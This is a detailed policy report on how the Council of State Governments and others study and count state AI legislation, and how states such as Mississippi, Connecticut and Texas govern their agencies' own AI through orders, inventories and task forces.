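# The Council of State Governments' research on AI in state government operations

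## The Council of State Governments and how it studies AI

The Council of State Governments (CSG) is a nonpartisan, nonprofit U.S. organization that serves elected and appointed officials from the legislative, executive and judicial branches of state government. Since 2023, its national and regional offices have published articles, briefings and a 50-state report on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that work concerns laws for businesses and consumers, but some covers how states govern the AI that their own agencies buy and use.

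### Origins, structure and funding

Henry Wolcott Toll, a Colorado state senator, founded the Council of State Governments (CSG) in October 1933, when a small group of state legislators met at a hotel in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Toll soon compiled a list of the country's roughly 7,500 state legislators because none existed. This account comes from a 2023 issue of *CSG Capitol Ideas*, CSG's quarterly magazine for state officials.

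The national office in Lexington, Kentucky, houses CSG's national research and publishing. Four regional offices (East, Midwest, South and West) hold annual meetings, train legislators and follow policy in their regions. A separate Justice Center works on public safety and criminal justice, and an office in Washington deals with Congress and federal agencies. CSG South's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation in the South*, an October 2023 slide briefing to the Oklahoma Senate, lists a budget of $58 million for CSG as a whole, more than 300 staff, 56 member states and territories, and 11 affiliated organizations.

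The briefing describes funding only for CSG's southern office, which serves 15 states with a staff of 12. The office gets its money from state appropriations, the private sector, and grants and foundations. The slide shows "60/40" beside state appropriations without explaining the split. It lists no private donors, so it is unclear whether technology companies help pay for work on AI policy. Federal money supports some of CSG's other activities. For example, the US Department of Justice funds a criminal justice program to which the Justice Center gives technical assistance, according to the Council of State Governments' *CSG Capitol Ideas* (2024).

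CSG's readers are largely the officials whose governments help to fund it. They do not have to join individually, and the Oklahoma senators learned from the slides that they were already members. Any of them can email a policy question to CSG's research staff, and CSG South also offers classes and policy publications. Much of CSG's AI research reports what legislatures have passed, with bill numbers, because a senator drafting an AI bill will usually want that information.

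### Six tools for governing AI inside state government

Suppose a state benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about food assistance. Route Fifty's *AI preemption 'top of mind' for state, local tech leaders* reported in January 2026 that Indiana runs a similar chatbot, Ask Indiana, which draws on the state's entire website. Ask Indiana is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. Florida set aside more than $4 million for a customer service chatbot at its health department, according to CSG South. Six tools can affect what the benefits agency does.

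An executive order is a governor's written directive to executive-branch agencies, issued without a legislative vote. Governors have used them to create task forces, designate state AI leads and set principles for using AI, according to the National Governors Association's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*. For the benefits agency, an order could specify who must approve the chatbot and which principles it must meet.

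An AI task force is a temporary or standing group, created by a governor or legislature, that studies AI and recommends policy. According to the National Governors Association's *Briefing on Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence*, most governors' orders that involve a task force require it to deliver a report or action plan, and some ask it to look for changes to purchasing practice. A task force might compare several agencies' chatbots and recommend common conditions for them, but it would not normally run or approve any of them.

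An AI inventory lists and describes the AI systems that state agencies use or plan to use. The entry for a chatbot might give its vendor, its purpose, the data it draws on and the official responsible for it. Without an inventory, a legislature will struggle to find out how many such systems the state already runs.

Procurement rules are the conditions a state sets for buying AI products or services. They apply at the contract stage, when the agency still has some bargaining power. When buying a chatbot, for instance, the state could require the vendor to share its test results or forbid it from training other products on residents' questions.

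Staff guidance tells public employees which uses of AI the state allows and with what data. A caseworker might be allowed to draft a letter with a chatbot but not to paste a claimant's medical records into it. In a report for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Hooshidary, Canada and Clark describe governments at every level as trying to reach a common understanding of allowable uses. By January 2025, at least 30 states had guidance for their agencies, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Governments Seek to Leverage AI's Promise While Mitigating Its Hazards* (2025). Some of that guidance also required inventories and impact assessments.

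Risk management is how an agency identifies, limits and monitors the harm that an AI system could do. For example, a family may go without food assistance for months because a chatbot wrongly told them they did not qualify. Before launching the system, the agency could write an impact assessment, which reviews the system's likely effects on people. It could also require human oversight, so that a caseworker can review and change the system's decisions or recommendations.

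### AI publications and events since 2023

CSG's first magazine feature of this period on AI, "The Advent of AI", appeared in *Capitol Ideas* in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cover line was "The Future for AI". The article is a light primer that explains the main styles of machine learning, reprints an answer from ChatGPT about uses of AI on websites, and covers worries about plagiarism, lost jobs and biased training data. Its main example from state government is Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to draft a data privacy bill. It does not discuss how an agency should buy or supervise an AI system. It also misattributes a quotation from the OpenAI researcher Scott Aaronson to "Sorenson".

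The briefing to the Oklahoma Senate in October 2023 came much closer to government operations. CSG South began with the problem of definition, setting a federal definition of AI from 2020 beside ones from Louisiana and Texas, including a Texas bill of 2009 that described AI as a computer application that "mimics human thought". The differences matter for any count of AI laws, since a broad definition brings in more bills. The staff then went through state laws and budget items and closed with five conclusions for the South:

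- study AI with a variety of stakeholders
- update existing data and consumer privacy law
- ensure human oversight and review
- increase literacy in AI and emerging technology
- continue to establish guardrails for responsible government use

These conclusions came from the most common legislative actions in the region. The list therefore records what southern legislators agreed on in 2023, and the slides contain no evidence that any of the five had worked.

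"AI in the States" followed in the first issue of *Capitol Ideas* for 2024. CSG let others republish it, and one repost, *What Does AI Policy in the States Look Like?*, identifies the writers, Wright and Souers, as a CSG policy analyst and a communications associate. They organized the article around six principles: collaboration across disciplines, protection from unsafe or ineffective systems, data privacy, transparency, protection from discrimination, and accountability. These came from legal scholars, technologists and the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022. The article also points states to the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, published in January 2023.

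In 2025 CSG also began training legislators in AI policy. Twenty-five legislators from nine Midwestern states and the Canadian province of Saskatchewan attended a workshop in Chicago on May 3 and 4 (CSG Midwest, 2025). The program covered state government operations, lawmaking, constituent services, consumer protection, schools, the workforce and the energy demand of data centers. CSG Midwest ran the event with a nonpartisan center at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which gave the legislators expertise from outside both government and the AI industry.

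CSG's largest AI publication, the third edition of its 50-State Scan, came out on November 19, 2025. Each edition compares all the states on one policy subject. StateScoop's *States are racing to legislate AI as the tech outpaces federal action* described the Scan as an account of how states manage AI's opportunities and risks. CSG's own announcement instead emphasized legislation "aimed at supporting the development and innovation of the AI sector" (Council of State Governments, 2025). Government's own use of AI is thus one theme among several in the Scan. The Scan also appears to be CSG's most recent research publication on AI. If so, none of this research covers the federal moves of 2026.

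### How CSG's staff gather their evidence

The 2024 article shows the method most clearly. It lists 29 laws enacted by 17 states, sorts them under the six principles, and describes a few at more length. It then draws on interviews with Matt Perault, who directed a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina, and two legislators to explain them. The Scan also combines legislation from across the country, selected examples and the views of officials, but on a larger scale.

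Citing bills and quoting legislators is a good way to find out what a law requires and why its supporters wanted it, and anyone can check a bill number against the state's records. It is a much weaker way to find out whether an agency complied. Both legislators in the 2024 article were talking about their own bills. Connecticut representative Holly Cheeseman praised a law she had cosponsored, which makes agencies review their AI systems. "You can't just buy something off the shelf," she told the Council of State Governments. Her account helps explain the law's purpose, but the article includes no agency official who had carried out such a review and no resident affected by an AI system.

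CSG also has an interest of its own. A 2023 issue describes its Washington office as "an advocate for state governments" and lists CSG among the "Big Seven", a group of associations that represent state and local government. In the same issue, CSG wrote that it "takes no position on state legislation or laws mentioned" in its research. The two statements are compatible because CSG can stay neutral between a Texas law and a California law while taking the states' side against the federal government.

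The Scan touches on that conflict. It recommends that lawmakers and constituents in each state decide their state's path for AI, as GovTech's *On AI, States Generally Seek Innovation With Protection* (2025) reported. That may well be good advice, but one would expect it from an organization of state officials, so it deserves more scrutiny than the Scan's description of a particular statute.

### The dispute over federal preemption

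Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws. The day before CSG published the Scan, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and warned that China would otherwise catch up with the United States in AI.

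Congress did not act, and on December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband program.

CSG responded publicly that month in a joint statement with the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), the National Conference of State Legislatures, the National League of Cities and the US Conference of Mayors. The signatories wrote that the order "risks weakening protections for Americans" and asked for a working group on AI across the levels of government, Route Fifty reported. NASCIO had already argued in May 2025 that states could not wait for federal action, and that a ban on enforcing their standards would damage public services and data protection.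 In January 2026 its director, Doug Robinson, proposed a compromise in which states could build on a federal minimum standard.

The patchwork argument is most persuasive for a developer that sells one model in every state and would have to meet fifty sets of duties. It is weaker against a state's rules for its own agencies, because there the state is a customer, and any large customer sets terms for what it buys. Vendors would still face contract terms that vary by state, but they already do with other software.

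Federal proposals in 2026 have moved some way toward that distinction. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the preemption would apply to laws on AI development. The same two members sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves state procurement and state rules for those who deploy or use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President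 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The executive branch has meanwhile tried to preempt state AI laws without a statute. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits against it from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may have influenced the change, but the timing does not prove it.

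As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones. Robinson asked for something similar in January. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The answer matters a good deal for state laws on AI developers but less for the benefits agency's chatbot, because the FRONTIER Act's procurement exemption would leave the state free to set the terms of the chatbot contract.

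## What its counts of AI laws and its state comparisons measure

States and U.S. territories proposed 252 AI-related measures in 2025, according to CSG's 50-State Scan. GovTech, citing the same document, reported that 12 states had not yet enacted any AI legislation. Because AI legislation includes bans on deceptive election videos as well as rules requiring agencies to test their AI systems, neither figure shows how many states govern their own use of AI.

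### What the Scan covers

As GovTech describes them, most of the Scan's example laws and bills deal with businesses or political campaigns. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 contains what the Scan calls the first consumer protections centered on AI. A Texas act requires explicit consent for the commercial use of biometric data. California prohibits malicious AI-generated media in election communications, and North Dakota requires a disclaimer on political media that uses AI to impersonate someone. A North Carolina bill targets algorithms that push up rents. The two examples that concern government itself are Texas Senate Bill 1964, on transparent use of AI by agencies, and Louisiana House Resolution 320, on AI training in education agencies.

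The Scan also covers AI in policing, schools and administration, along with partnerships such as California's work with the chipmaker NVIDIA on workforce training. It cites a finding that only 32 percent of Americans trust AI. GovTech reported that task forces, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection could help increase trust.

The Scan closes with six lessons for legislators:

- transparency and accountability are the "cornerstones" of AI governance
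- people should keep oversight of AI
- consumers and citizens need protection
- legislators should attend to the effects on workers
- they should also attend to environmental sustainability
- states are leading while federal regulation remains limited

Transparency and human oversight apply directly to agencies, and CSG South had already recommended oversight in 2023. Few legislators would object to either, but harder decisions follow, such as which official reviews an AI system's recommendation and whether that official has the time and authority to reject it.

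### The seven competitiveness indicators

CSG also compares the states using seven measures that it calls "State AI Competitiveness Indicators". Two of them describe a state's AI companies. One counts the state's firms on Forbes's list of the top 50 AI companies. Many states probably score zero on this measure, whatever their agencies do, because the list is short and its firms may cluster in a few states. The other measures venture capital investment in startups. A benefits agency might gain from having a good vendor nearby, but it can buy its chatbot from a company in any state.

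Three more indicators describe physical infrastructure. The number of data centers shows where companies have put their computing capacity, but an agency can rent that capacity from across the country. Annual net electricity generation matters to companies that want to build data centers, but it also reflects the size of the state and its power industry. Cloud infrastructure capability comes closest to what an agency needs, since many generative AI tools run in the cloud. But a state with excellent commercial cloud services may still keep its benefits records in an old system that chatbots cannot read.

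The sixth indicator is the percentage of jobs that require AI skills. Where the percentage is high, an agency may have more people to hire, or it may face more private employers that can outbid it. This is the only one of the seven indicators that GovTech describes as a percentage. If CSG did not adjust the others for population, large states have an advantage on most of them.

The last indicator is the introduction of AI legislation to support development. It is the only one that describes state government activity, and it covers the legislature rather than the agencies.

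CSG's name for the tool describes it as a comparison of AI industries, and none of this is a fault for that purpose. But a high score is not evidence that a state's agencies use AI well. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which compares up to 36 countries, makes that misreading less likely by reporting economic competitiveness separately from policy and governance. CSG could do the same for the states.

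### Whether more AI bills make a state stronger

GovTech noted that a state counts as more competitive under CSG's indicators if it has more AI measures. There is a reasonable case for this, since bills that fund training or research may help an AI industry directly, and vendors know what a state will expect of them once its rules are settled. The Scan also draws on experts who argue that differences among state laws do not hinder partnerships with companies and may enable them. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that fewer AI bills fail in states with stronger business ecosystems. They suggest that companies help legislators improve the drafts. That would fit CSG's view but would not show that bills attract companies.

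A count of AI bills should not treat a research grant and a strict licensing rule as equivalent, whatever one thinks of any particular bill. *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned about state policies "that could threaten innovation and the broader digital economy". The group represents companies that such bills would regulate, so its warning is hardly neutral. CSG may have left out the restrictive bills, since the indicator refers to legislation that supports development. GovTech's account is ambiguous on this point because it also refers simply to the quantity of measures related to AI.

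Counting bills at introduction is a bigger problem because most never become law. The Beeck Center's *State-Level Digital Transformation Policy Scan* (2024) identified 894 AI bills introduced since 2019, of which 126 (14 percent) had been enacted. Denford and colleagues also found that richer states have more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. A high count may therefore reflect a wealthy state with a busy legislature, and a single legislator can raise it by filing bills that have no chance of passing. A count of enacted laws, sorted by purpose, would be a better indicator.

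### Three counts from 2023

Counts of AI legislation depend heavily on what they include, as the figures for 2023 show. In October 2023, CSG South told the Oklahoma Senate that at least 39 states had proposed 227 AI bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) is another association serving legislators, and its *State Legislation Update* (2024) lists only at least 115 bills and resolutions for 2023, of which legislatures had enacted or adopted 27. The 29 enacted laws from 17 states in CSG's 2024 magazine article go back to 2019.

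CSG South and NCSL both counted proposals, but NCSL's total is lower, probably because the two defined AI bills differently. Bills filed late in the year cannot explain the gap, because NCSL updated its figure in January 2024, about three months after the Oklahoma briefing. CSG South gave no rule for what it counted as "AI-related", but its examples are broad, including a New York bill on tax credits for films that replace workers with AI and a West Virginia pilot that uses AI to catalog road conditions. NCSL reported deepfakes and consumer data privacy separately, and legislators introduced more than 350 bills on consumer data privacy that year. NCSL's AI total therefore probably leaves out many bills on those subjects, though the slides do not include its counting rule.

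Other counts for 2023 also fall below CSG South's. The Wilder School, a public policy school at Virginia Commonwealth University, put the number at 132. MultiState, a government relations firm, put it below 200 in its tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

NCSL's count of 27 enacted measures and The Council of State Governments' count of 29 are close only by coincidence. NCSL's figure covers one year and includes resolutions, which often just call for a study. The Council of State Governments covered about five years and described its subject as bills "focused on regulating the design, development and use of AI". The bill numbers printed in its article add up to 27 state measures, not 29, and two of them date from 2018. The article dates 14 of the measures to 2023, but half of those are consumer data privacy laws, which NCSL reported separately. Without them, the article lists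 seven measures for 2023, compared with NCSL's 27.

NCSL's categories help explain the difference because they include studies, appropriations and health care, and many measures of that kind do not regulate AI. CSG did not apply its own description strictly either, since its list includes several study groups and a Louisiana resolution. For readers interested in agencies, the most relevant part of the article is the four measures that CSG describes as directing agencies to analyze the AI systems they already use, while most of the 29 measures concern other things.

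### Counts for 2025 and after

CSG's 252 is one of several figures for 2025. *How different states are approaching AI*, by Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), used a tracker from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. Denford and colleagues used the same tracker four months later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private companies. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, and the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* reported much higher totals.

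| Source | AI bills or measures in 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---:|---|
| FPF | 210 | Bills that could affect private companies |
| CSG's Scan, as reported by GovTech | 252 | States and territories |
| Dawson and colleagues | 260 | Brookings tracker, to June 27 |
| Denford and colleagues | 386 | Brookings tracker, to October 20 |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | Bills in 45 states, to late October |
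| University of Florida | Over 1,000 | Preliminary dataset |

CSG's figure, published in November, is slightly below the Brookings figure for June. CSG may have stopped counting around the middle of the year or used a narrower definition. The news reports on the Scan give neither a cut-off date nor an inclusion rule. According to StateScoop, the Scan also refers to "thousands" of state AI bills since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That must be a broader count, because 252 a year would total well under one thousand.

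The counts differ even more for bills on government use of AI. Dawson and colleagues counted 22 such bills by late June 2025, four of them signed into law. The University of Florida counted 223 on public-sector governance, and NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) lists 251 in its government category, almost as many as CSG's total for all subjects. The Wilder School noted that many bills cover several subjects, which may be part of the reason. One tracker may list such a bill under one heading and another under three.

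These differences are much easier to handle when the counting rule is published, because readers can see the choices behind a count even if they disagree with them. CAID's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from a data center at the University of Denver, separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" bills, in which AI is a tool in another field such as health care. It finds both kinds with about 128 keyword patterns. The researchers tested the patterns on roughly 650 hand-coded bills and dropped 36 that were too general, including "data" and "bias".

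The newest figure in the table, 386, comes from Denford and colleagues, who published it in March 2026. It covers only 2025, and they planned to repeat the analysis after the 2026 legislative sessions ended.

### Code for America's ratings of state governments

Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their digital services, rates the governments themselves. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2025) put the 50 states and Washington, D.C., at one of four levels in each of three categories:

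- Leadership and governance covers whether a senior official is responsible for AI and whether agencies coordinate through a common group.
- Capacity building covers staff training and partnerships that bring in expertise.
- Technical infrastructure covers whether agencies have usable data, computing resources and vendors.

Code for America differs most clearly from CSG in the last category. CSG counts the data centers in a state, while Code for America praised Colorado for a statewide inventory of its data. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *The State AI Readiness Index* (2025) takes an approach similar to Code for America's, rating states' readiness to use AI in public services on government, workforce, data and infrastructure.

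Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) combined the three categories into one "readiness" stage and added ratings for piloting AI, running it in daily operations, and measuring its impact.

| Year and category | Early | Developing | Established | Advanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025: leadership and governance | 7 | 16 | 25 | 3 |
| 2025: capacity building | 14 | 23 | 10 | 4 |
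| 2025: technical infrastructure | 9 | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| 2026: readiness | 8 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| 2026: piloting | 10 | 18 | 19 | 4 |
| 2026: implementation | 26 | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| 2026: impact | 29 | 15 | 7 | 0 |

Eighteen states rose in overall readiness between the two years, including Montana, which rose two levels, and none fell. States look much weaker in the later stages. To rate "Established" in implementation, a state should keep an inventory of its working AI systems, name someone responsible for each, and review them regularly. Only 11 states reached that level, and none rated higher.

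These ratings reflect agency practice much more closely than a bill count does. However, Code for America's researchers worked mainly from public documents, although states could correct the drafts. A state that publishes a lot may therefore rate better than one that does equally good work but publishes less. The 2026 analysis also concentrates on generative AI and benefits delivery, so it could miss good work in other areas, such as transportation.

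The impact rating needs the most caution. Public data on the results of AI projects is scarce, so where it was missing, Code for America rated a state's capacity to evaluate impact instead. As a result, Connecticut, Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi all rate higher for impact than for implementation, which would be odd if the rating measured results. The commentary is also sometimes more positive than the ratings. It places most states between Developing and Established in implementation, but 26 of the 51 governments rate Early.

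Code for America also has a stake in the subject, since it helps states adopt AI and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, helped fund the 2025 assessment. The ratings probably reflect a real difference between Texas and Wyoming, but small differences between states deserve little weight.

Even with those limits, the ratings suggest that legislative activity is a poor guide to agency practice. CSG South's briefing ranked southern states by the number of AI bills they filed from 2003 to 2023. Virginia came first, followed by Texas and Alabama in a tie, then West Virginia and Florida. In 2026 Code for America placed Texas among the national leaders, but it rated West Virginia and Florida Early in all four stages, Alabama in three and Virginia in two. Georgia and North Carolina were outside the top five for bills, yet both were rated Advanced in readiness. This comparison is not conclusive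 because it covers only a few states and the two sets of figures are from different years.

In 2024, state legislatures considered more than 150 bills on government use of AI, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, while only 24 percent of state chief information officers said their state had data governance in place for generative AI.

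## State examples: executive orders, task forces and inventories

CSG South's 2023 briefing to the Oklahoma Senate includes four measures on how states study or oversee their own use of AI: Texas House Bill 2060, Connecticut Senate Bill 1103, Louisiana Senate Concurrent Resolution 49 and Arkansas Senate Bill 656. The briefing describes each in a few lines on a slide. These summaries convey the states' aims fairly well, but Connecticut never created the state AI office that CSG South attributed to its law.

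### Measures in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas

CSG South credited the Texas law with creating an AI advisory council and a statewide inventory of AI systems "in use or consideration". But the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* requires agencies to list "automated decision systems", meaning algorithms that use data analysis to make or support government decisions. That definition could cover an old scoring formula that ranks benefit claims for review, even without machine learning, but probably not a chatbot that a press office uses to polish speeches. The inventory was therefore a poor measure of how much generative AI Texas agencies use.

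For the systems it did cover, the law required detailed reports from agencies in the executive and legislative branches. They had to say whether a system made final decisions without a person and whether an independent third party had tested it. They also had to report foreseeable capabilities beyond the planned use, running costs and any free products from vendors.

Louisiana's resolution told a joint legislative committee on technology and cybersecurity to study how AI affects state operations, procurement and policy. According to CSG South, the committee had to report at least 60 days before the 2024 session, but MultiState's *States Studying AI* describes the committee as meeting within 60 days of the session's start. CSG's accounts also differ from each other. Its 2024 magazine article groups the resolution with measures that direct agencies to analyze their AI systems and report to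 the governor, while CSG South says legislators did the study and reported to the Legislature. A legislative study is a weaker tool because a committee can study AI without any agency having to examine its own systems.

The Arkansas measure dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It created a task force that reported on how agencies could share data for decisions that use AI and machine learning. CSG South gave no findings from that report. Data sharing is still relevant because a system that checks eligibility for food assistance may need wage records that another agency holds.

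None of these three measures stops an agency from using a particular system. Many public-sector AI bills likewise require only reports, pilot projects or task forces, according to WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, but Connecticut went further.

### Connecticut's AI office

The Connecticut bill introduced in February 2023 would have put an Office of Artificial Intelligence inside the Department of Administrative Services. An agency that wanted an automated system would have had to give the office at least 60 days' notice. The office would then have had 90 days to check the system for unlawful discrimination and could have forbidden the agency to use it. If the office missed its deadline, the agency could have gone ahead. From July 2025, the office could also have re-examined systems already in use and ordered agencies to stop using them.

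Legislators dropped the AI office from the bill before the final vote. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 1103* (2023) lists what a Senate amendment removed, including designated officers in two departments and an AI advisory board. The list does not include an office, so a committee had probably already replaced it with the officers. The amendment also replaced the task force with a working group. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), which the governor approved on June 7, does not create an AI office. *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI* (2023), an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the final bill less ambitious than the original.

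The change mattered because it gave the decision to agency heads. Under the enacted law, each agency assesses a system's likely impact before launching it, using procedures from the state's Office of Policy and Management. The agency head then decides whether the system would discriminate unlawfully. The Department of Administrative Services assesses systems again once they are in use. Having agencies review their own systems before launch is probably quicker and cheaper than using a separate office, but an agency head who has promised a new system by a certain date has a reason to approve it. The public inventory offsets this a little because it must show whether each system had an impact assessment before launch, which lets journalists and legislators look for those that did not.

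CSG South gave its briefing four months after the law passed. It may have relied on a bill tracker, because LegiScan's *CT SB01103* (2023) still lists the office in its summary, next to the final text. MultiState's *AI Policy Overview* has the same error. CSG's 2024 magazine article leaves the office out, but it says the law requires agencies to ensure their AI is "fiscally responsible", which the enacted law does not. The phrase may come from the bill the Connecticut General Assembly first considered, which would have required a record of each system's costs and savings. Legislators who want to copy one of CSG's examples would benefit from reading the enacted text first.

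### How a governor's order works

Neither CSG's 2024 article nor the Oklahoma slides name any governor's order on AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of State Executive Orders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that eight states had issued AI orders or policy memos by December 2023. Oklahoma's governor created an AI task force on September 25, 2023, weeks before CSG South addressed that state's senators. The National Governors Association's *State Resource List* (2024) lists orders from the same year in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. None of these four states is among the 17 in CSG's article. CSG was looking for enacted bills, which left out executive orders, so a reader who relied on the article would have missed one of the main ways states govern their own AI.

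Mississippi's Executive Order 1584 is not a CSG example either, but the state published an account of how the order came about and what agencies did next. In August 2024, Mississippi formed a group to study AI, which reviewed the policies of 11 other states and worked with the governor's office on a draft. Governor Tate Reeves issued the order on January 8, 2025, according to the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services' *2025 Mississippi State Agency AI Inventory* (2025).

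An executive order binds the agencies that answer to the governor. It does not normally bind the legislature or the courts, and how far it binds separately elected officials depends on state law. Connecticut acted by statute, which allowed it to include its attorney general and treasurer and to set parallel duties for its courts.

The Mississippi order set out principles such as fairness, privacy and security, and required a statewide inventory. Reeves also told agencies to appoint AI coordinators and write policies, according to StateScoop's *North Carolina joins growing number of states establishing AI frameworks*. His order covers AI in general, whereas most of the governors' orders that the National Governors Association reviewed in February 2024 focused on generative AI.

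Some orders call for one report on a fixed date, while others spread the work over years. California's governor signed an order on September 6, 2023, and his administration released the first required report 11 weeks later. Mississippi sent agencies an inventory request three months after its order and published a summary of the results in November 2025.

A task force created by an executive order usually reports to the governor. In Mississippi, agencies sent their inventories to the Department of Information Technology Services, which combined them. If an agency ignores an order, the main remedy is the governor's authority over the person who runs it.

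A new governor can amend or withdraw an executive order by signing another one. That would not cancel signed contracts or erase a published inventory, but it could end the duty to update the inventory. A spokesman for Governor Josh Shapiro told Axios that Pennsylvania's 2023 order on generative AI still guided the state's AI purchases two years later (*How states are making their own rules for AI*, 2025). Shapiro issued that order himself, so this is weak evidence that it would outlast him.

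North Carolina's September 2025 order put more emphasis on permanent staff and structures. Governor Josh Stein created a leadership council, an AI "accelerator" at the Department of Information Technology, and an oversight team in every agency. The council develops training, promotes AI literacy among the public, and advises the governor and agencies, who still make the decisions.

The oversight teams are the clearest difference from Mississippi, where each agency appoints a coordinator. A team can include a lawyer, a security specialist and someone who runs the program, and it is more likely to keep working when one person leaves. But a small licensing board may struggle to staff a team. Mississippi's order has the advantage of requiring an inventory, and anyone can check whether the state completed it.

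### How Mississippi made its inventory

On April 15, 2025, Mississippi sent its agencies a standard spreadsheet. An agency that was neither using nor considering AI could instead return a letter from its head saying so. Requiring the letter was sensible because it distinguished these agencies from those that never replied. The deadline was June 1, but the state had to start chasing missing replies in September, and it set a new deadline of October 17.

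For each system, the form asked about:

- its name, vendor and type of AI
- whether it was in use, on trial or still in planning
- the sensitivity of its data
- how far people remained involved in its decisions
- whether the agency had policies that covered it

The department reported that all 98 agencies, boards and commissions on its list replied. They submitted 243 entries, including 166 for AI already in use. Most of the AI was for internal work, and only 28 entries involved any use by the public. Microsoft products made up about 36 percent of the total and OpenAI products about 20 percent. Agencies rated 198 entries as low risk and 13 as high risk. They said that people made the decisions entirely in about 70 percent of cases, while 14 entries involved fully automated decisions.

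The most useful finding for the governor was probably that agencies had no AI-specific policy or procedure for 187 of the 243 entries. General rules on security and acceptable use of technology still applied, but the inventory showed where staff had gone ahead with AI without rules written for it.

Some of the department's percentages don't match its own counts. Its summary, *2025 Mississippi AI Inventory* (2025), puts the share of agencies using AI at 51 percent, but the full report counts 44 of 98 agencies, or 45 percent, with at least one system in use or on trial. The report also says that 45 projects, "or 14%", involve confidential data, but 45 is about 19 percent of the total. The 14 percent figure covers only projects whose data is all confidential. The error is significant because the department uses the percentage to argue for stronger safeguards, and the correct figure strengthens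 its case.

The department acknowledged that some agencies listed related configurations separately while others grouped them, so the number of entries is also only a rough measure of how much AI an agency uses. The Arts Commission reported 19 projects, as many as the Department of Environmental Quality and more than the Department of Transportation. That total may reflect heavy use of AI or the way the commission counted its projects.

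Such an inventory can miss AI that agency leaders do not know about, such as a personal chatbot account or a feature a vendor has added to existing software. The department warned of underreporting and misclassification, and it did not describe any independent inspection of agencies' systems. The agencies also supplied the risk ratings, which are a good starting point for deciding which systems to examine but weak evidence that the other 198 are safe.

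States also make different choices about what an inventory covers and who sees it.

| State | Systems covered | Frequency | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | AI in use by state agencies | Every year | The public, through the state's data portal |
| Texas, under House Bill 2060 | Automated decision systems that agencies develop, use or buy | Once, by July 2024 | The state technology department, the advisory council and legislative committees |
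| Mississippi | AI in use, on trial, in development or in planning | First completed in 2025 | The technology department, which published totals |

Connecticut's inventory is the easiest for residents to use, and its yearly update matters because agencies add new tools quickly. Texas asked for more information about costs and testing, which would help legislators judge whether a system was worth keeping. Mississippi's inventory includes planned systems, so officials can raise concerns before an agency signs a contract.

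### Task forces in Texas and Alabama

Texas gave its advisory council seven members and a short life. Two were legislators, who served as co-chairs, and one came from the state's technology department. The governor appointed the other four: an ethicist, an AI academic, an expert on police use of AI and an expert on constitutional rights. The law set this timetable:

- The council had to meet by November 1, 2023.
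- It had to give agencies an inventory form by March 1, 2024.
- Agencies had to return their inventories by July 1.
- The council had to report to the legislature by December 1.

The report had to cover how government AI affects residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and recommend policies against unfair discrimination. The members had only five months to review inventories from two branches of government, and they received no pay or reimbursement for expenses.

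Digital Policy Alert's *Terminated Act relating to the creation of the artificial intelligence advisory council* records that the council ceased to exist on January 1, 2025. The inventory requirement expired with it. The December date was well chosen because it gave legislators a report just before their 2025 session. But Texas would need a new law to find out what its agencies had acquired since July 2024.

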